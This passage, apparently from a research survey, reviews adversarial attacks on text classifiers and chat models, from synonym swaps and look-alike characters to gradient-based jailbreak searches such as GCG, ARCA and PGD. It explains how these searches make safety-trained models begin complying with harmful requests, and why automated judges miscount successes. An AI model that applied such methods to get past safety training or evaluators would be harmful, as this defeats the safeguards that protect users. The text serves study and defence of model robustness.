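BERT-Attack is slow on rare words that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces, because it tries combinations of replacements for the pieces. With 48 options per piece, a four-piece word has 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, combinations. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) used a version of the attack that swaps whole words to keep the running time of its tests manageable.

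The other attack, *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), replaces a word with one that BERT predicts from the context, or inserts a new word beside it. BERT's suggestions fit the context but may change the meaning. For example, it may well suggest "bad" to replace "good" in "the food was good". Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore filtered the suggestions with a sentence encoder, but encoders often give opposites a high similarity score too.

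On Yelp reviews, replacing words cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95% to 31%, inserting words cut it to 25%, and doing both at the same positions cut it to 12%. TextFooler cut it to 27% in this test but to 6.6% in Jin and colleagues' own test, so the set-ups clearly affected the results a lot. On a dataset of short questions, the attack gained little from changing more than 40–50% of the text, which was only three or four words. Each attack takes one query per word to rank the words and up to 50 more for every position it tries.

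Inserting words produced some of the clearest errors. The classifier labeled "This film offers many delights and surprises" positive, but labeled "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" negative. "Platform" is odd, but "lovely" and "pleasant" make the review more positive.

### Did the meaning survive?

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved meaning. On a five-point scale where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Jin and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but they had asked only whether the sentences were similar.

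A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "a" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. People also correctly told real film-review sentences from TextFooler's 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. People now mostly agreed that the meaning had survived, but the attack on BERT rarely worked:

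| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after tightening | Attack success rate, before and after tightening |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence limit and 15.0% without the grammar check. A few convincing errors remained even under all three limits. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's answer.

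The same study also reversed the ranking of the two searches. The researchers used the TextAttack library to change the search while keeping everything else the same. Under TextFooler's loose limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under the tight limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler had looked stronger because it accepted worse swaps. However, its greedy search needed far fewer queries under the loose limits, 77 per text compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

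### A stricter count, and some replies

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, thought that people overlook changes in meaning when they compare two long texts, so they asked people to rate individual word swaps. The seven-point scale measured agreement that the meaning was the same, with 5 as "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, as did 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

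An attack usually needs several swaps, and one bad swap can spoil the text. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that use i of them, the estimated share of acceptable attacks is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being acceptable, an attack that makes three swaps has only a 1.4% chance of being acceptable. Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's kept the meaning.

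The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, since readers probably object more as the number of changes grows. The estimate could also be too low. But even if all the good swaps were in the same quarter of the texts, only about a quarter of the attacks would be acceptable, however many swaps each used.

There are better replies to the criticism. Hauser and colleagues themselves point out that very high similarity thresholds reject many swaps that people would accept, so the fall to 5–15% probably overstates how robust BERT was. A text can also lose some of its meaning but keep its label. "Terrible acting" and "horrific acting" differ slightly in meaning, but both are complaints. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged the sentiment of texts from nine attacks. They gave the correct label to 71.86%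 of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. By that measure, most of the attacks' successes were real errors by the model, though people mislabeled texts from five of the nine attacks significantly more often than the originals.

Whether an edit preserves the correct label also depends on the task. When the task is to rate writing quality, a clumsy synonym can change the correct rating by making the writing worse. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), people judged 65% of the good responses to be bad after TextFooler had edited them, so an automatic evaluator was right to give those responses lower scores.

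Later benchmarks check the examples before using them. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) combined automatic filters with human review and rejected more than 85% of the examples from most attacks. The filters also removed many examples that failed to transfer to other models, so that figure doesn't measure only lost meaning. Another approach is to fix a list of allowed synonyms and try to prove that none of them can change the label, but Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that such proofs did not yet scale to large models.

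Some papers still compare attacks that differ in both their search method and how strictly they limit changes. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a new genetic attack that cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it only to 27.6%. But the new attack changed almost twice as many words and had no limits on part of speech or similarity of meaning, so its search may not be any better.

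### Letters that look alike

Readers also miss some changes that don't involve synonyms, such as swapping a letter for one from another alphabet that looks the same on a screen. Many letters have such a lookalike. A computer stores it under a different number, so the tokenizer produces different tokens, much as it does for a typo.

*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes about two characters per text. The attack chooses them using explanation tools, which show how much each word contributed to a classifier's answer, and tries to keep that explanation looking the same. Its success rate reached 79–80% against BERT and similar models when classifying sentiment, news topics and questions.

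Look-alike attacks are easy to undo, because a program can replace known look-alikes with ordinary letters before classification. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alikes fooled a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text 41% of the time, but only 2% of the time after such a clean-up. A greedy word-swap attack on the same classifier failed on 49 of 50 texts, probably because the classifier relied on patterns throughout the text rather than a few telling words. Even a model of BERT's generation can be hard to fool with synonyms if the task gives it enough evidence to use.

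Large language models cope surprisingly well with damaged spelling. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2025), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues filled texts with typos, shuffled the letters of nearly every word, and inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. Many models still performed well on text that people could barely read. Look-alike characters are a partial exception. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many of them but not all. Random damage is an easier test than damage chosen by a search. According to Tuck and Verma, a 2024 character attack called Charmer had high success rates against both BERT and large language models.

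### Same text, different tokens

An attacker can even change the tokens without changing the text, so the meaning a reader gets stays the same. If a vocabulary contains "great", "gr", "eat" and all the single letters, the word "great" can be one token, two tokens ("gr" and "eat") or five single letters. A five-letter word can be cut in four places, so there are up to 2⁴ = 16 ways to split it. A tokenizer always picks the same one, so an attacker normally has to bypass it and feed tokens to the model directly.

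*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks and found that they kept up to 93.4% of their performance when text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was its own token. The models seemed to treat the text as misspelled. Models without instruction tuning imitated the apparent misspellings and their output degenerated into nonsense, while tuned models still answered fluently. Splitting text into characters even improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%.

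Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models were generally more robust. However, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness varied widely with the language and the task as well as the model. The paper links these differences partly to how finely a tokenizer normally splits text in each language.

### Large language models as classifiers and judges

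A large language model can classify text without special training if the prompt describes the labels. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers on tasks such as spam detection. An existing method, in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without analyzing the target's answers, succeeded at most about 1% of the time.

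They then gave the attacking model feedback. In their main method, one language model explains the target's label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. If the rewrite doesn't fool the target, the cycle repeats, up to eight times. This worked far more often, on more than half of the texts in most tests, although the attacker had access only to the target's labels. A simpler version with fixed instructions also did well, but some of its successes are doubtful because it cut many messages down to fragments that the Llama model used as a checker still rated as similar.

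These results don't show directly how much harder GPT-4o is to fool than BERT, because nobody ran the same attack on both. TextFooler tests hundreds of versions of a text and keeps the changes that most hurt the model's prediction, while the unguided edits were made without such a search. The results suggest that large models withstand the careless rewording an attacker might try first, but that a persistent attacker who can rewrite whole sentences can still fool them. Word swaps also still work, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) showed by improving on earlier swap attacks against Mistral and GPT-3.5.

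Rewording can also make models less accurate at answering questions about a supplied text. In one set of tests in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 100% to 76% and GPT-5-nano's from 98% to 80%. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy by much more, 70 or 80 points, but the task and the attack were different. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano are small models from 2025, and GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are older still, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

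Developers increasingly use language models as judges to score other models' answers, and a judge should give a paraphrase the same score as the original. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on the model and the wording of its prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives developers a way to test a particular judge before relying on it. It paraphrases or reformats some answers to check that the score stays the same, and rewrites others to make them wrong and check that the score changes. Both tests are needed because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the first.

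## How were token attacks carried over to models that follow instructions?

When a language model sorts reviews or scores answers, an attacker can still try to change the label it assigns. An assistant's reply has no such label, and thousands of different replies to a request may satisfy the attacker. The attacker therefore needs a number to track, after each token swap, whether the model is getting closer to giving any one of them.

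Attacking an assistant is in one respect simpler than attacking a classifier. An attacker who edits a review to fool a classifier must keep the review's correct label the same, which is hard to check. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this check is unnecessary when the goal is a reply the model should never give, because no change to the prompt makes that reply acceptable.

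The attacker controls only the user's message. The chat program adds its own tokens after that message to mark where the reply begins, so the attacker's tokens never come directly before the text they are meant to influence.

### A loss for the first few words

Let Y be the set of all replies that would satisfy the attacker. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the ideal loss as

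−log of the sum of p(y | prompt) over every reply y in Y.

Nobody can compute this, because Y is far too large. Picking one complete reply from Y would be too narrow, since the model might put the same content in other words. The attacks of 2023 instead used a short opening, t₁ to t_H, and left the rest of the reply free:

loss = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | prompt, t₁, …, t_H−1).

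The attacker supplies the opening of the reply, so one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. Letting the model write a reply and then scoring it would take one pass per token.

Suppose a user asks in English for a pasta recipe, and an attacker wants the assistant to answer in French. The attacker chooses "Voici une recette" ("Here is a recipe") as the opening of the answer. The table shows the effect of one swap in the prompt. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

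| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Voici | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| une, after "Voici" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| recette, after "Voici une" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whole opening | 0.0084 | 0.126 |
| Loss | 4.78 | 2.07 |

Most of the loss comes from the first word. After "Voici", the other two words are likely, and the recipe will probably continue in French, although the loss covers only the first three words.

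For requests that a model refuses, Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request and restating it. If they had targeted only an agreeable first word, the search might have found a suffix that changed the request, for instance to ask for a joke, and the model would have agreed to that instead.

### Why a reply continues as it began

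Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how much a model's safety depends on the first words of its reply. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize", the figure fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an answer rarely follows a refusal.

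When Qi and colleagues forced safety-trained models to begin their replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. They also found that the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

Their explanation is that training gives a model little practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start them with half of one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that would lower its score. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense. An attacker who controls the first few tokens therefore gets past most of what the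 training changed.

### Searching for prompts with chosen outputs

The method that came first in 2023 wasn't aimed at assistants. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find failures in ordinary language models before release. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o together. The user supplies a score φ(x, o) that is high for the behaviour of interest, and ARCA tries to maximise

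φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The second term, weighted by λ, favours pairs in which the model would produce o after x. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, every token in o also has a probability above 0.5, so a model that always picks the most probable token will produce o.

ARCA changes one token at a time and, like HotFlip and its successors, uses the first-order estimate to decide which replacements to test. It averages estimates taken at several random tokens, because a single estimate is less reliable for tokens far from the one where it was taken. For output tokens, the gradient reflects how a token affects the ones after it but not how likely the token itself is, so the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero for the last output token. ARCA takes each output token's own likelihood directly from the model's probabilities.

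In one test, the researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-2 name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%. GBDA, which uses gradients to adjust a table of token probabilities and then takes the most probable token at each position, never got above 5%. Some prompts exposed factual errors. For example, "Oklahoma Senator" produced John Cornyn, who is from Texas. ARCA, but not AutoPrompt, also found French-looking prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, such as "estchef tenant", which it continued with "in the city".

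### When a failed attack proves nothing

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on models in a chat format in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The models included Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to behave as an assistant. The attacks could choose up to 30 tokens, placed either before or after the user's question, and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

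| Attack and position | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA, before the question | 67% | 2% | 6% |
| ARCA, after the question | 84% | 61% | 8% |
| GBDA, before the question | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| GBDA, after the question | 16% | 10% | 1% |

The low figures for Vicuna could mean that its training had made it robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find adversarial inputs that existed. To distinguish between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. For example, a language model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. The researchers used brute force to find similar cases in GPT-2, where some sequence of tokens produced an output that normally had a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each attack could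 find a sequence that produced the same output.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues warned against treating failed attacks on better-defended models as evidence of robustness.

These tests didn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, because they used a different model and harmless outputs. Better evidence came from assistants that accept images as well as text. The researchers used the gradient to change an image's pixels in small steps, which made every model they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. They conjectured that a stronger search over text would do the same to a text-only assistant.

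### From AutoPrompt to GCG

Zou and colleagues published such a search the next month. They called it greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request alone and changes only a suffix after it:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix and compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen opening.
2. Use the first-order estimate to shortlist the most promising replacements at every position in the suffix.
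3. Draw a random sample of single-token swaps from all the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each sampled version to find its exact loss, and keep the version with the lowest.
5. Repeat from the new suffix.

In the published experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens with 256 candidates for each, which makes 5,120 possible swaps per round. GCG tested 512 of them, so 500 rounds took 256,000 tests.

AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the positions. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, call the modifications subtle, and Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. The change makes sense given later work by Su and colleagues on search systems, in which candidates spread over many positions were far more likely to include the best swap.

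To build a universal suffix, GCG adds up the gradients and losses for several requests, much as Wallace and colleagues' trigger search averaged them over reviews. It scales each request's gradient so that no single request dominates the shortlist, and it adds a new request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. The sum can also include losses from several models, which is straightforward if the models share a tokenizer, because their gradients then have entries for the same tokens.

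### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, whose weights anyone could download. In one task, the attack succeeded only if the model produced an exact harmful string. In the others, it succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request.

| Model | Method | Exact string | One suffix per request | One suffix for 25 requests | The same suffix on 100 new requests |
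|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GBDA and another relaxation method, PEZ, never exceeded 11% on any of these tasks.

GCG's advantage was large when the output had to match exactly, and when one suffix had to work on many requests to Llama-2. On requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well, so a method from 2020 could already defeat Vicuna once the target was an opening that agreed to the request. This suggests the choice of loss mattered as much as the better search, at least for weakly protected models. ARCA's 8% on Vicuna a month earlier also supports this, although the task there was different, since it involved producing toxic phrases in the middle of unrelated conversations.

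The result that drew most attention was on commercial models, whose weights Zou and colleagues didn't have. They built suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, and tried them on 388 requests:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

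These figures are out of date, since much newer models have replaced all five. The researchers also told the companies about the attacks before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working. The PaLM-2 figures are somewhat high because an attempt counted as a success if the model complied in any of eight replies.

Part of one suffix read like an instruction to repeat the request at the start of the reply, which is roughly what the loss rewards. This happened even though the search started from an arbitrary string and had no term that favoured readable text.

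### Later measurements and the position of the tokens

GCG remains a standard test, with mixed results. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran it on five open models with about seven billion parameters each, using 100 requests from Zou and colleagues' collection. They also built versions that put the attacker's tokens before the request. The last two columns count an attack as successful if the same tokens work in either place.

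| Model | Built and tried before the request | Built and tried after the request | Built before, tried in both places | Built after, tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-2 | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

The suffix rates for Llama-2 and Vicuna are somewhat lower than the 56% and 99% in the original work, but comparable. Neither position is best for every model. Trying both can only raise the success rate, since it gives the attacker a second attempt, but the 16-point rise for Vicuna shows that testing only one position can miss many successes. Position mattered more in Carlini and colleagues' test, where moving the tokens from before the question to after it raised ARCA's success rate on LLaMA from 2% to 61%.

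In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) limited GCG to ten rounds, so their success rates can't be compared with those from 500 rounds, but they can be used to compare versions of one model. For Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests after training on example answers, 52% after further training on preferences, and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. GCG also succeeded more often on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training (67%) than on the ordinary version (36%). Yet the extra training helped against both of the other attacks in the study, including one in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request as readable text, where the success rate fell from 98% to 75%.

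### When the opening and the answer part ways

A low loss guarantees only that the reply is likely to start with the chosen opening. The probability of that opening is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that starts with it, including useless ones, so a search can lower the loss by making useless replies more likely.

To check how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard kind of opening on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and usually began with the chosen opening, then stopped or went on to something else. One reply to a dangerous request gave gardening advice instead.

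Suffixes with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more of these incomplete or unfaithful replies, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. When the researchers forced the opening directly, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, the refusals disappeared but the failure rate was still high.

Those results seem to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that forced tokens led to harmful replies more than half the time. But Qi and colleagues forced the first tokens of an actual harmful answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues forced only a sentence agreeing to give one. The studies also used different models and standards for success. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to recover from familiar openings. This evidence suggests that a reply that starts by complying is still more likely to continue than a refusal is to turn into an answer, but the tendency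 is weaker in newer models.

The loss can also be high when the attack has worked. In the pasta example, a reply that starts with "Pour quatre personnes" ("For four people") is in French, as the attacker wanted, but the target "Voici une recette" may still have a very low probability. Zhu and colleagues found this mismatch in Llama-3, which seldom starts a reply with the first word of the standard opening. An opening closer to how the model usually replies gave both a lower loss and more successes, so some of GCG's failures on Llama-3 came from the choice of target and are weak evidence of the model's safety.

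Other losses can also be satisfied without producing the intended behavior. One alternative is to make a list of common refusals less likely. According to *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), this led Llama-2 to refuse in the style of Shakespeare instead of using the listed phrases, telling the user "thou art but a scurvy knave". Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a neural toxicity classifier as part of ARCA's score. The search found text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic, so they switched to a simpler word-by-word score.

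### Who decides that an attack worked?

The loss doesn't show whether an attack worked, so a person has to read the replies or a program has to classify them. An early rule, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) took from Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I apologize", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule counts gibberish and a refusal in Shakespearean English as successes, and it counts a reply that complies in full but mentions that the act is illegal as a failure. Carlini and colleagues' rule, which looked for a toxic phrase anywhere in the reply, erred in the other direction when it counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

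Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, either one trained for the purpose or a general chat model given instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with people's labels on 596 replies. The specialised judge had a precision of 0.835 (83.5% of the replies it flagged were really harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (it flagged 97.4% of the harmful ones). Three chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. A judge's count of successes equals the true number times recall divided by precision. The specialised judge would therefore overcount by about 17%, while the count from the chat model with the lowest recall would be only 6 or 7% of the true number.

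Judges also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected success rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Suppose that two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 for one model, the reported rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, it is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge errs differently on its replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense suffixes cause more false successes than readable prompts do, because they produce stranger replies.

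On the hand-labelled replies in Zhu and colleagues' study, common judges always classified direct refusals correctly but often counted incomplete or unfaithful replies as successful attacks. For Gemma-2, they put the attack success rate at nearly 40%, when the true rate was 10%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results from 6,642 human labels. One automatic judge had flagged all of the labelled replies as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use because it leaves out all the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised, but the flagged replies are the ones that determine whether a reported success is real.

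A judge's false alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge mistakes one harmless reply in a thousand for a successful attack, and its errors are independent, an attacker who collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The same study found this pattern with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly misspelled copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

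Two success rates aren't comparable if one attack had more attempts, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which GCG succeeded 31% of the time on Llama-2-13B and a rival method 89%. GCG was scored on one reply per request, and the rival on the best of 392. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies give a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama-2-7B without any suffix, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. This was partly because some requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

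## Which search methods work best, and how are they compared?

GCG is one of dozens of methods for finding tokens that lower a chosen loss. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) tested 33 methods published since 2019.

Tokens can't change gradually, and search methods deal with this in three ways. HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG always work on real tokens and use the gradient only to shortlist swaps for testing. Continuous relaxation treats each position as a mixture of tokens, adjusts the mixture in small steps, and later rounds it to a real token. Gradient-free search tries changes and keeps the ones that lower the loss.

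### Mixing tokens and rounding them

A relaxed search allows any non-negative weights that add up to 1, instead of only one-hot vectors, and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. In the film-review classifier, a mixture of 70% "great" and 30% "superb" has the embedding 0.7 × (2.4, 0.0) + 0.3 × (−0.6, 0.6) = (1.50, 0.18). No word has this embedding, but the classifier can still process it, and a slight change in the weights changes the loss only slightly.

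Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built GBDA on this idea. It keeps a table of scores, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. If θⱼ is the score of token j at some position, its weight there is

exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) divided by the sum of exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T) over all tokens v.

Each g is random noise, redrawn each time, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the token with the highest noisy score gets nearly all the weight, so each draw is close to choosing one real token. The weights still change smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can follow a gradient. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had used the same technique on discrete inputs. GBDA also penalises text that has a low BERTScore or to which a language model assigns low probability.

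Once the scores are good enough, GBDA draws real texts from them until it finds one that fools the classifier or reaches a limit. It cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which had no access to gradients, left 10.6% in a similar test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts may fail to fool the classifier even when the search has minimised the relaxed loss.

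For example, suppose an embedding is a single number x, and the attacker wants to minimize the loss (x − 1)².

| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | −1 | 4 |
| Token B | 4 | 9 |
| Token C | 2 | 1 |
| 60% A and 40% B | 1 | 0 |

The relaxed search can bring the loss to zero by mixing A and B. Rounding to the token with the largest weight then gives A, with a loss of 4. The best real token is C, which isn't in the mixture. Rounding to the token with the nearest embedding would find C here, but in a deep network a nearby embedding can have a quite different effect.

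The longer the suffix, the less likely sampling is to pick the favoured token at every position. If each of 20 positions has 95% of its probability on one token, a random draw has only a 36% chance of picking all 20 favoured tokens.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, tried to keep this loss small throughout the search. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard attack on images. In their version for text, each round has four steps:

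1. Change the weights by a small step along the gradient.
2. Move them to the nearest valid weights. For example, (0.8, 0.5, −0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0), which removes the third token from the mixture.
3. Push the weights towards fewer tokens if they are still too spread out.
4. Round each position to its largest weight, run the model on the real tokens, and remember the best version so far.

In one example, this narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. The version in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also turns the rounded tokens back into text and tokenizes it again, as Wallace and colleagues' trigger search did. Another relaxation, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), penalizes the difference between the mixtures and their rounded versions.

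After 60 seconds of computing per prompt, PGD succeeded on 87% of prompts to Vicuna, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD ran 28 rounds per second, while GCG ran 0.3 because it tests hundreds of candidates in each round. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. But PGD sometimes ran for many rounds without finding a better real prompt, and they concluded that effective prompts are much harder to find among real tokens than among relaxed ones.

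### How much do real tokens lose?

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) measured this on a harmless task, making a model answer English prompts in German. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its replies in some direction. Akar built one for German from the average difference between a model's activations on German and English texts. The attack then searched for a 20-token suffix that would produce the same activations from the input alone.

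One search used GCG on real tokens, and the other used gradient descent on soft tokens, which are embeddings that can take any value. Soft tokens are even less constrained than GBDA's mixtures, which must be averages of real embeddings. The table shows the share of 30 prompts that the model answered in German.

| Model | Strength of the steering vector | Real tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
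| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

When Akar rounded the soft tokens to the real tokens with the nearest embeddings, the model no longer gave any German answers. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes this method as perhaps the most straightforward way to interpret a soft prompt, but searching among real tokens from the start worked far better.

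The size of the gap is less certain. The test used only 30 prompts, so Gemma's 53.3% is 16 German answers, and running the model at higher numerical precision raised that to 21. The gap also has two possible causes. The vocabulary may contain no suffix as good as the soft one, or it may contain one that GCG didn't find.

In the last row, the soft tokens did worse because Qwen often returned an empty reply. Akar suspects the steering vector was too strong at that setting. The soft tokens matched the target activations more closely than real tokens did, so here a lower loss came with fewer successes.

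### Searching without a gradient

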